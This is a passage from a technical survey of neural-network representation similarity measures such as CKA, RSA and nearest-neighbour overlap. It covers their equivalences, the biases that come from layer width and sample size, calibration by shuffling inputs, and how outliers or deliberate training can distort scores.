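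Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that one form of RSA is the same as CKA. If K is a Gram matrix, the squared distance between inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

RSA is exactly linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the distance matrices and compares them with a cosine. Each squared distance is Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix. We centre D by subtracting its row and column means and adding back the overall mean. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along each row, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down each column. The result is −2 times the centred Gram matrix, and the factor −2 cancels in the cosine between two such matrices. The proof doesn't cover versions of RSA that use ranks.

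Without centring, RSA can score unrelated representations well above zero, because distances are never negative. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, where CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA is about 1/3. Similarly, two single units with activations (1, 1, −2) and (1, −1, 0) are uncorrelated, but the squared distances between their activations are (0, 9, 9) and (4, 1, 1), and the cosine between those lists is exactly 1/3.

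### CKA with a Gaussian kernel

CKA can also use a Gaussian kernel, often called an RBF kernel, in place of the inner product:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Williams shows that this version is equivalent to centred RSA on the transformed distances 2 − 2k, which level off at 2. Pairs of inputs that are far apart therefore count as almost as dissimilar as pairs that are very far apart, so smaller distances have more influence on the score.

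Researchers usually set the bandwidth σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, since a fixed σ would make the score depend on the scale of the activations. At very large bandwidths, the score approaches linear CKA. At very small ones, each input is similar only to itself, so both kernel matrices approach the identity and CKA approaches 1 for any two representations without duplicate rows. For [a, b] and [a, c], where linear CKA is 0.50, the Gaussian version gives 0.56 at twice the median distance, 0.72 at the median and 0.98 at half of it. Using only four inputs exaggerates the effect, but a high score at a small bandwidth is never evidence of similarity by itself.

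In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on image classifiers, CKA with an RBF kernel identified the right layer about 99% of the time when the bandwidth was 0.4 or 0.8 times the median distance, as did linear CKA. Accuracy fell to 80.6% at 0.2 times the median. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear one by default, which has no bandwidth to choose.

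### Nearest neighbours

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the geometry. For each input, we list its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest in Y, and count what share of them the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all inputs:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Some papers instead divide by the number of inputs that appear in either list, which gives the Jaccard similarity. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

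Nearest-neighbor overlap computed with Euclidean distance is unaffected by rotation, uniform scaling, translation or any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. Huh and colleagues used it in 2024 to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable networks converge on a common representation, even when one processes images and another text.

The choice of k sets the scale of the comparison. In the example, the overlap is 1 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2. The scale also depends on the number of inputs, since ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that overlaps at the same k on datasets of different sizes measure agreement at different distances.

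CKNNA combines neighbour overlap with CKA. It takes the cosine between the two centred Gram matrices, but only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used it in *RL's Razor* (2025) to measure how much fine-tuning changes a language model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Among models with similar accuracy on a new task, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.

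The published CKNNA formula uses the same set of shared neighbour pairs in the numerator and the denominator. As written, it measures whether the similarities agree among shared neighbours but ignores how many neighbours the representations share. For the four inputs at k = 2, it gives 1. If the denominator instead includes each representation's own neighbours, unshared neighbours lower the score, and the result is 0.5. A CKNNA value is therefore hard to interpret without checking the code to see which denominator was used.

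The table summarises the indices, assuming centred columns, Euclidean distances and, for Procrustes, matrices scaled to length 1. The last column gives each index's score for [3a, b] and [3a, c].

| Index | Changes it ignores | Typical use | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, translation | Finding shared linear features | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99% threshold | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | The same, with less noise | 0.50 |
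| PWCCA | Uniform scaling, translation | The same, favouring large features | 0.75 |
| Linear regression, X from Y | Any invertible linear map of Y; rotation and uniform scaling of X; translation of either | Testing whether Y contains X | 0.90 |
| Procrustes cosine | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | Clustering many networks | 0.90 |
| RSA, Spearman | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation, any change that keeps the order of distances | Comparing models with brains | 0.50 |
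| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | Matching layers across networks | 0.988 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = median distance | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | Emphasising smaller distances | 0.993 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation, any change that keeps the order of distances | Comparing image and text models | 0.50 |
| CKNNA, k = 2 | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | Local changes after fine-tuning | 1 or 0.50 |

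### Why two indices disagree on the same data

CKA can be high when neighbour overlap is close to zero. In the earlier example of one feature with variance 9 and nine with variance 1, suppose the large feature splits 1,000 inputs into two equal groups. Replacing the nine small features with unrelated ones leaves CKA at 0.90, apart from chance correlations, but the Procrustes cosine is 0.50 and mean squared CCA is 0.10. An input's ten nearest neighbours all belong to its own group, but the small features determine which ones they are. The two representations therefore share only about 2% (10/499) of each input's ten nearest neighbours. The appropriate score depends on whether we care about the groups or the detail within them.

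The reverse can also happen. Shi and colleagues prove that two representations can agree on the full order of all distances, and so on every neighbour set, while CKA is close to zero. They start with activation vectors of length 1 and construct a second representation in which each squared distance d² becomes

2 − 2 exp(−βd²/2)

This function always increases with d, so the order of the distances stays the same for every positive β. As β grows, however, all the distances approach the same value, √2. The inputs become almost equidistant, and only tiny differences preserve the order. CKA compares the sizes of the centred similarities, so it falls towards

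√(effective dimension / (n − 1))

The effective dimension of the first representation is the squared sum of its covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which is roughly the number of directions in which the inputs vary. With an effective dimension of 10 and 1,000 inputs, CKA falls to 0.10, while neighbour overlap and Spearman RSA remain exactly 1.

This extreme case needs many dimensions, because n equidistant points require n − 1 dimensions. A layer of 4,096 units has enough dimensions for 1,000 inputs but not for 75,000. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier results that rule out such cases when both representations densely sample the same low-dimensional space.

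Milder versions could arise from training. Shi and colleagues analyse an idealised model of contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related inputs close together. In this model, two learners with different training objectives order distances the same way but space them differently, so CKA between them stays below 1 however much data they have. However, experiments on trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of the theory's predictions. A low CKA therefore doesn't rule out agreement on order, but the result doesn't establish how often different spacing explains a low score in practice.

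A similar disagreement occurs between real models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared image and language models after correcting each index for chance agreement. The trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but significant neighbour overlap remained. The models agreed on which inputs were close together but not on how close. Different spacing could produce this pattern, but Shi and colleagues show that this method of correcting for chance could also have removed the trend in CKA.

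Plotting the distances in one representation against those in the other helps separate the explanations for a low score. If the points lie close to a rising curve, the representations agree on order and differ in spacing. If they scatter widely, they disagree on which inputs are similar. Both patterns lower CKA. For independent noise around the curve and many inputs, Shi and colleagues find that the noise multiplies CKA by about

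1 / √(1 + σ²/ς²)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in the squared distances, and ς is the typical size of the noise-free squared distances after centring. Noise as large as the signal would therefore reduce CKA by about 29%.

### Different formulas called CKA

Two papers can also report different values of "CKA" for the same activations because they use different formulas. Cloos and colleagues found 12 variations of CKA in five code packages (*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*). The variations differ in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and whether the score is CKA itself or its arccosine.

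[a, b] and [a, c] give a different value for each of these versions:

| Kernel | HSIC estimator | Scoring | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Original (Gretton and colleagues) | CKA | 0.50 |
| Linear | Off-diagonal entries of the centred Gram matrices only | CKA | 0 |
| Linear | Unbiased | CKA | −0.50 |
| Gaussian, σ = median distance | Original | CKA | 0.72 |
| Linear | Original | Arccosine | 1.05 radians |

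The estimators differ this much only because there are four inputs, and the gaps shrink as the number of inputs grows. Taking the arccosine reverses the scale, so a larger value means less similarity.

Cloos and colleagues also compared the variations on 100 pairs of synthetic datasets, each with 40 inputs and 20 features. They added increasing amounts of noise to one dataset in each pair. The variations still disagreed, and no simple rescaling converted one into another.

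## Width and sample size: why unrelated layers score above zero

On a finite set of inputs, two independent units almost always have a small nonzero correlation by chance. Linear CKA adds up the squared covariances for all pairs of units, one from each representation, and two layers of 4,096 units have almost 17 million such pairs. On 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of this width can score 0.80.

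### The score of two random representations

Suppose X and Y are unrelated, and each row of X and Y is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let Tx be the total variance of X's units and Dx their effective dimension. Dx equals the width of X if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and is smaller otherwise.

CKA is the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, so we need the typical size of their entries. A diagonal entry of XXᵀ is an input's inner product with itself, which is always positive and averages Tx. An off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different inputs. It averages zero, and its mean square is the sum of the squared covariance eigenvalues, which equals Tx²/Dx.

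The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices. Each of the n diagonal products is about TxTy. The off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and contribute nothing on average, so the total is about nTxTy.

For the denominator, we add up the squared entries of each matrix. In XXᵀ, the n diagonal entries contribute about Tx² each and the roughly n² off-diagonal entries contribute Tx²/Dx each, which makes nTx²(1 + n/Dx). The same holds for Y, so

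CKA ≈ nTxTy / √(nTx²(1 + n/Dx) · nTy²(1 + n/Dy)) = √(Dx/(n + Dx) · Dy/(n + Dy))

This formula is approximate because it divides the expected numerator by the square root of the expected sums in the denominator, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. The error is small unless there are very few inputs. When each layer has one unit, for example, CKA is the squared correlation, which averages exactly 1/(n − 1), while the formula gives 1/(n + 1).

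For units of equal variance, the chance scores are:

| Widths | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 and 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 768 and 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The derivation shows that the chance score comes entirely from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Every input resembles itself in both representations, and CKA counts this as agreement. As the width grows relative to the number of inputs, the off-diagonal entries shrink relative to the diagonal ones, so both matrices approach multiples of the identity. The score then approaches 1 whatever the representations contain, as it does with a very narrow Gaussian kernel.

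Width also inflates the score of representations that really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two representations that mix a shared signal with independent noise. For a fixed number of inputs, CKA tends to 1 as the width grows, however weak the shared signal. If both have p units of equal variance and the true CKA is c, the approximation above extends to

CKA ≈ (nc + p) / (n + p)

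The expected score is therefore a weighted average of the true CKA and 1, with the number of inputs as the weight on the true CKA and the width as the weight on 1. With 1,000 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, the expected score is 0.58 for layers of 768 units and 0.85 for layers of 4,096. At the larger width, layers with a true CKA of zero would already score 0.80 on average, only 0.05 lower.

Other indices have different chance scores. Mean squared CCA has a higher one than CKA, averaging 768/999, or 0.77, for two unrelated layers of 768 units and 1,000 inputs. Procrustes scores also rise with width. Neighbour overlap between unrelated layers averages k/(n − 1) at any width, or 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,000 inputs. Gröger and colleagues also found no width effect in Spearman RSA, which leaves out each input's comparison with itself.

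### Why real activations are less affected

Trained networks usually concentrate their variance in relatively few directions, so their effective dimension is far below their width. Suppose a layer has 4,096 directions and the variance along the i-th is proportional to 1/i. Its effective dimension is 48, and two unrelated layers of this kind would score about 0.05 on 1,000 inputs, compared with 0.80 if the variance were equal in every direction.

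We don't need to know the effective dimension in advance to find the chance score. If we shuffle the rows of Y and average CKA over all possible shuffles, the result is exactly

√(D̂x · D̂y) / (n − 1)

where D̂x and D̂y are the effective dimensions computed from the n inputs at hand. This takes almost no extra computation, because D̂x is just the squared trace of the centred Gram matrix divided by the sum of its squared entries. However, D̂x should not replace Dx in the earlier formula. It can't exceed n − 1, and for 4,096 equal-variance units and 1,000 inputs it is only about 800. Putting 800 into the earlier formula would give a chance score of 0.44 instead of 0.80.

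Comparing scores across layers or models of different widths is unsafe even when their effective dimensions are low. On 1,000 inputs, the chance score is 0.03 for two layers with an effective dimension of 30, 0.23 for two layers with an effective dimension of 300, and 0.08 for one of each. A study of model size could therefore find that larger models are more alike merely because their effective dimensions are higher. In two families of image models, Gröger and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in width, always on the same 1,024 images. The score a pair needed to beat chance rose with the pair's total width (correlation 0.88).

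Comparing a narrow layer with a wide one has a further problem, because the wide layer's extra variance lowers the highest score they can reach. Suppose a layer of 4,096 equal-variance units contains an exact copy of a 768-unit layer, and its other units are independent of the copy. Compare it with a 4,096-unit layer that has no relation to the narrow one:

| | Unrelated wide layer | Wide layer containing the narrow one |
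| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 inputs | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited inputs | 0 | 0.43 |

On 1,000 inputs, the unrelated layer scores higher than the layer with the copy would score on unlimited inputs. Readers therefore cannot interpret a raw value of 0.59 without knowing the widths, the effective dimensions and the number of inputs.

### Debiased CKA

The usual correction removes the diagonals. Song and colleagues published an unbiased estimator of HSIC in 2012, which means that its average over random sets of inputs equals the true value. Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices of X and Y with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 be a column of n ones. Then

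HSIC_u = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries and adds them up. The other two terms do the centring without comparing any input with itself. The formula needs at least four inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula.

Unlike plain linear CKA, debiased CKA can be negative. If two representations are unrelated, an unbiased estimate of their HSIC averages zero, so negative values on some sets of inputs must balance positive values on others.

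The four-input example from earlier sections shows how this happens. For [a, b] and [a, c], the three terms in the square brackets are 0, 10.67 and −16, so HSIC_u is −5.33/4 = −1.33. Each representation's HSIC_u with itself is 2.67, so debiased CKA is −1.33/2.67 = −0.50. The pairs of inputs furthest apart are 1 and 4, and 2 and 3, in [a, b], but 1 and 3, and 2 and 4, in [a, c]. Without the diagonals, this difference in distances outweighs the similarity elsewhere.

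With more inputs, negative values are usually tiny. For unrelated Gaussian representations of any width, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of about √2/n for n inputs, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. A slightly negative score therefore indicates no detectable similarity, not that the representations are opposites. It's best not to round negative scores up to zero before averaging, since that would bring back some of the upward bias.

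Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) argued for using debiased CKA. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticizes their argument. The CKA score of two random matrices depends on the ratio of inputs to units, but Murphy and colleagues observed that debiased CKA gives 0 for such matrices at any width. They concluded that debiasing also removes CKA's sensitivity to the number of units, and applied debiased CKA to brain recordings.

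Chun and colleagues accept the observation but reject the conclusion. Plain CKA also falls to 0 for random matrices as the number of inputs grows without limit, which shows that debiased CKA corrects for having too few inputs. Debiased CKA still depends on the number of recorded units when the true similarity is above zero and those units are only a sample of a larger population.

### When the units are a sample too

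Sampling units biases the score in the opposite direction. The linear HSIC of X with itself includes pairs that match each unit with itself, and these terms are large because they are squared variances. They make up 1 in 200 of all pairs in a sample of 200 units, but would make up only 1 in a million in a population of a million. A small sample therefore makes the denominator of CKA too large and the score too low.

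For units of equal variance, Chun and colleagues find that the expected value of debiased CKA is about

true CKA / √((1 + (Dx − 1)/px) · (1 + (Dy − 1)/py))

where px and py are the numbers of sampled units, and Dx and Dy are the effective dimensions of the full populations. If both populations have an effective dimension of 300 and we record 200 units from each, two perfectly aligned populations score only 0.40, however many inputs we use.

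The correction leaves out pairs in which a unit meets itself and averages over the rest. The numerator needs no such change if the two samples of units are independent. The researchers tested the correction on recordings from two monkeys viewing photographs. They compared separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal, for which the true CKA should be 1. The corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while plain and debiased CKA were much too low.

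The correction also changed a comparison between brains and image networks. Early network layers resemble V1, an early stage of visual processing, more than late layers resemble IT, a late stage. But the corrected similarity between the two monkeys' brains also falls, from about 0.6 in V1 to about 0.3 in IT. Relative to that similarity, the networks match both regions about equally well.

This correction is unnecessary for most comparisons of artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit in a layer. It matters when they keep only a random subset of the units to save memory. If applied to complete layers, it estimates the similarity of two hypothetical populations from which the units might have come, rather than the similarity of the layers themselves.

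*Centered Kernel Distance* shows how much this choice matters with an example of two independent matrices of random Gaussian numbers. If the matrices include every unit in each layer but only a sample of the inputs, the true CKA is 0, because more inputs would show that no two units correlate. If they include every input but only a sample of the units, the true CKA is 1, because with unlimited units every input would be equally far from every other in both representations, and the two Gram matrices would be proportional. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, plain CKA gives 0.80 in both cases, which is much too high for the first and too low for the second.

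### A distance with an unbiased estimator

CKA computed from three unbiased HSIC estimates is still biased, because it involves a square root and a division. Chun and colleagues show that the remaining bias shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow. It shrinks further if we average the HSIC estimates over several independent samples before dividing.

*Centered Kernel Distance* proves that, when units are sampled, no estimator can remove the bias completely. Suppose every unit of X has the activation pattern a. Each unit of Y has the pattern a with probability q, and otherwise has an uncorrelated pattern b of equal variance. The true CKA between the two populations is

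q / √(q² + (1 − q)²)

No method can estimate CKA without bias from a fixed number of sampled units. The only information a sample gives about q is the number of Y's sampled units that have pattern a, which follows a binomial distribution. Any estimate's expected value is therefore a polynomial in q, and because the true CKA is not, the two can't be equal over any range of q. A similar argument rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance.

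The paper proposes the squared centred kernel distance (CKD²) as an alternative:

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 · HSIC(X, Y)

after dividing each Gram matrix by its number of units. This formula only adds and subtracts, so unbiased HSIC estimates give an unbiased result. The paper uses Song and colleagues' estimator for the last term, and Chun and colleagues' correction for the other two.

It also limits how much the estimate varies between samples. With ε = 1/n + 1/px + 1/py,

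variance ≤ C · (CKD² · ε + ε²)

where C depends on how extreme the activations of individual units can be. Since ε adds the three contributions, increasing only the number of inputs eventually stops helping. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units in each sample, ε is 0.003, and ten times as many inputs reduce it only to 0.0021. The bound does not get worse when the inputs are more complex, which matters for natural images or text. It does not give usable error bars, because the paper makes no attempt to find a tight value for C. For these, the paper recommends resampling the inputs and units together many times, except when the distance is close to zero, where that method is unreliable.

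CKD² depends on scale, so it can't directly replace CKA. If a and b have variance 1, the squared distance between [a, b] and a copy with every value doubled is 4.5, while their CKA is 1. Dividing by the scale would fix this but bring back the ratio that makes CKA biased. The distance is more useful when the scale of activations is meaningful. In a comparison of four image networks and six brain recordings, it recovered the order of the pairwise similarities from small samples more accurately than CKA did, probably because computing CKA also requires estimating the scale of each representation.

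### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues use a method that works for any similarity index. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in X are paired with those of a random input in Y, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times gives the permutation null, the distribution of scores for representations with the same widths and variances but no relation between their rows.

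With 200 shuffles and a significance level of 5%, the procedure is:

1. Put the real score s and the 200 shuffled scores in order.
2. Take the 191st of these 201 values, counting from the smallest, as the threshold τ.
3. Compute the calibrated score, max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).
4. Compute the p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, adding 1 and dividing by 201.

A calibrated score of 0 means the real score is no higher than the threshold, and identical representations still score 1. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, because shuffling only rearranges a Gram matrix already in memory.

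In their simulations, calibrated CKA agreed closely with debiased CKA. This follows from the formula for related representations. With equal widths and equal-variance units, the raw score is about (nc + p)/(n + p) and the threshold is slightly above p/(n + p). Putting these into step 3 gives approximately c, the true CKA. For example, with 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, a raw score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80 give a calibrated CKA of 0.25.

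The calibrated score no longer matches the true CKA when the widths differ. For the 4,096-unit layer that contains a 768-unit one, the raw score of 0.74 and the threshold of 0.59 give a calibrated score of 0.35, but the true CKA is 0.43. Debiased CKA is therefore the better estimate of the amount of similarity for linear CKA between complete layers. Shuffling is still useful for testing whether there is any similarity, and for indices that have no debiased version.

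The shuffles must also account for how the inputs were collected. If the rows are tokens from 100 texts, tokens from the same text tend to resemble each other in both representations. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up these groups and can make the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend preserving these groups, for example by shuffling whole blocks of rows. Using one token per text avoids the problem.

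*Centered Kernel Distance* says that this kind of calibration corrects overconfident claims about similarity but not biased sampling of inputs or units. That objection is right, because shuffling only estimates the score that unrelated representations would get on the same data. It can't show what related ones would score on better data. In the example where perfectly aligned populations score 0.40 because only 200 units were recorded, the chance score is close to zero when there are many inputs, so calibration leaves the result at about 0.40. Calibration can't correct for unrepresentative inputs either, because every shuffle uses the same ones. It also counts any similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs as real. For complete layers, only the objection about inputs applies.

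### The best of many layer pairs

When researchers compare two models, they often don't know which layers correspond, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs. Even if all the scores were due to chance, the highest would be above average, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess is at most proportional to

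σ√(log M)

where M is the number of pairs and σ describes the spread of the chance scores. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of pairs is smaller than M.

How much this matters depends on σ. For Gaussian representations and 1,000 inputs, σ is about 0.001, and the best of 1,024 independent pairs would score only about 0.005 above the average. With 100 inputs, the excess would be about ten times as large. A search for the best pair can be more misleading when layers differ in effective dimension, because it favours the pairs with the highest chance scores. If most layers in both models have an effective dimension of 30 but one layer in each has 300, a search using plain CKA on 1,000 inputs would select those two layers, with a score of 0.23, even if the models were unrelated.

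If each pair is calibrated separately at a 5% significance level, about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs would exceed their thresholds by chance, and the search would pick the best of them. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search for each shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, which keeps the relations between layers within each model intact, then score all pairs and record the highest score. They then put the real maximum through the four steps above, using the shuffled maxima in place of the shuffled scores.

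In simulations with unrelated layers, the raw maximum rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128, but the calibrated maximum stayed stable. Calibration can hide real matches when layers have very different chance scores. In the example above, the layers with an effective dimension of 300 would set the threshold at about 0.23, so a real match with a score of 0.15 between two other layers would get a calibrated score of 0. Using debiased CKA for the search would largely avoid this, since its chance scores are centred on zero for every pair.

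### Whether larger models converge

These corrections matter most for Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of images and texts from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The models' layers had from about 190 to 8,192 units, so the chance scores could differ greatly. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then measured how closely this score followed the language model's capability:

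| Index | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models. Calibration removes much of the trend for the global indices but hardly any of it for those based on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

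The result is about how similarity changes with model capability, not whether the models are similar at all. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both global and local indices. The correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 suggest that the trend is weaker rather than absent.

The results for debiased CKA are harder to explain because it already corrects for width, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with capability until calibration removed the trend entirely. For Gaussian representations, searching over layers would raise scores too little to matter unless the scores were tiny. But chance scores may vary much more in real activations, for example because a few unusual inputs dominate the Gram matrices.

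A calibrated CKA of zero also doesn't prove that two representations disagree. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two representations have identical neighbours but the inputs are almost equidistant. Shuffling the inputs then hardly changes the centred Gram matrix, so the real score is barely higher than the shuffled ones and the calibrated score is close to 0. Calibrated CKA would therefore miss models becoming more alike in their neighbours, which neighbour overlap would detect.

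The same problem weakens the evidence that models disagree about distances even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues drew this conclusion from CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel. The raw scores were close to 1 but, for most pairs of models, not significantly above chance. Such a narrow kernel brings both kernel matrices close to the identity, so shuffling hardly changes them, and the test would give this result whether or not the models agreed on local distances. With a kernel five times as wide, the models were significantly similar again.

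## How a few large coordinates, directions or inputs dominate a score

Cosine and CKA both give large activations disproportionate weight, so a few of them can determine the score. Using enough inputs and a debiased estimator brings CKA between unrelated layers close to zero, but this helps much less when a few activations are far larger than the rest.

Suppose two activation vectors each have 100 coordinates of 1 or −1, in unrelated patterns, and one more coordinate that equals 20 in both. The large coordinate adds 400 to the inner product, while the products of the other coordinates roughly cancel. Each vector has a squared length of 500, so the cosine is about 0.80, even though the other 100 coordinates are unrelated. Flipping the sign of the large coordinate in one vector would change the cosine to about −0.80.

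CKA weights shared directions by their variance in both representations, so a direction with ten times the standard deviation of another in both gets 10,000 times the weight. A single input can also dominate, because its inner product with itself is its squared length, which CKA squares again. Among 1,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 30, if one input is 14 times as long as the others, its inner product with itself adds more to the denominator than all the inner products among the other 999. CKA moves towards 1 if both representations have the same outlier, and towards 0 if only one has it.

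### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated how far CKA can fall in the second case. They start with a centred representation X and make a copy in which some of the inputs all move a distance c in the same direction. S is the set of inputs left in place. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

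ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/q · √D

- ρ is the share of inputs left in place.
- m is the average activation vector of the inputs in S, before the move. Since X is centred, m is close to zero if S is a random selection, and long if S was already a separate cluster.
- q is the average squared length of all the activation vectors in X.
- D is the effective dimension of X.

For example, if half the inputs stay in place, the first factor is 1. With ‖m‖²/q = 0.05 and D = 25, the limit is 1 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

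Neither the distance nor the direction appears in the limit. Once c is large, nearly all the variance in the copy is between the inputs that moved and those that didn't, and CKA measures how much of X's variance follows the same split. If X varied only between these two groups, ‖m‖²/q and D would both be 1 for an even split, and CKA would stay at 1 however far the groups moved apart.

The move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also show that if a flat boundary separates the two groups, we can choose a direction so that the same boundary still separates them, with the margin on each side unchanged.

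The theorem also covers a single outlier. After centring, moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so we can set ρ = 1/n, which makes the first factor 1/(n − 1). For an input of typical length among 10,000 inputs, with D = 25, the limit is 0.0005.

That limit makes the danger look greater than it usually is, because the input has to move a long way. If it moves in a direction that the other activations don't use, and c is in units of the typical activation length, then

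CKA ≈ 1/√(1 + c²·c²·D/n²)

In this example, the input must move about 59 times the typical length to bring CKA down to 0.5. That distance would be very unusual for most inputs, but in a language model the first token of a text often lies even further out.

### What the experiments show

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube whose centre was 1.1 away along one axis. They then moved the second set of points further away. Linear CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. Gaussian CKA also fell, except with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, which is so narrow here that CKA would stay near 1 regardless of the change.

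The low scores seem reasonable, although the researchers regard them as counterintuitive because the points within each cloud kept their positions relative to each other. Two points in the same cloud are typically about 13 apart, so the original gap of 1.1 between the clouds was tiny. I estimate that about a third of each point's ten nearest neighbours were originally in the other cloud, and the move replaced all of those neighbours.

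Their test on a trained network is more convincing. They took the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found a linear classifier that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of one class at a time without crossing any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved versions fell to nearly 0, although the same classifier worked on both. Moving the representation of a single image out of 10,000 could also make CKA very low, but only at much larger distances.

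They also trained networks to produce misleading CKA heatmaps. Starting from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy, they continued training with one loss that kept the outputs close to the original ones and another that pushed the layer-by-layer heatmap towards a chosen target. They lowered the weight on the heatmap whenever validation accuracy fell too far. The resulting networks had these accuracies:

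| Target for the linear CKA heatmap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% |
| Pictures, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword | 85.3–85.7% |

In the network whose layers were all similar, training had moved part of one class far from everything else. This is close to the method in the theorem, although the training did not specify it.

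Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a similar problem when training networks to learn different features. Each new network was penalized for high CKA with an earlier one. The penalty helped in image classifiers, where a linear probe on a group of such networks reached 35.7% accuracy on a new dataset, compared with 29.8% for a group trained without it. In language models, CKA fell but performance on unfamiliar text did not improve. The gradients of the prediction loss also remained similar between models, so Yunis concludes that training had lowered the score while leaving the outputs much the same. This evidence is indirect, since similar gradients don't guarantee similar outputs.

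Davari and colleagues say that they don't want to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models. The optimised heatmaps show that CKA can mislead, but we need examples from networks that weren't trained to change their CKA to show that this often happens in ordinary training.

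### The blocks in large image networks

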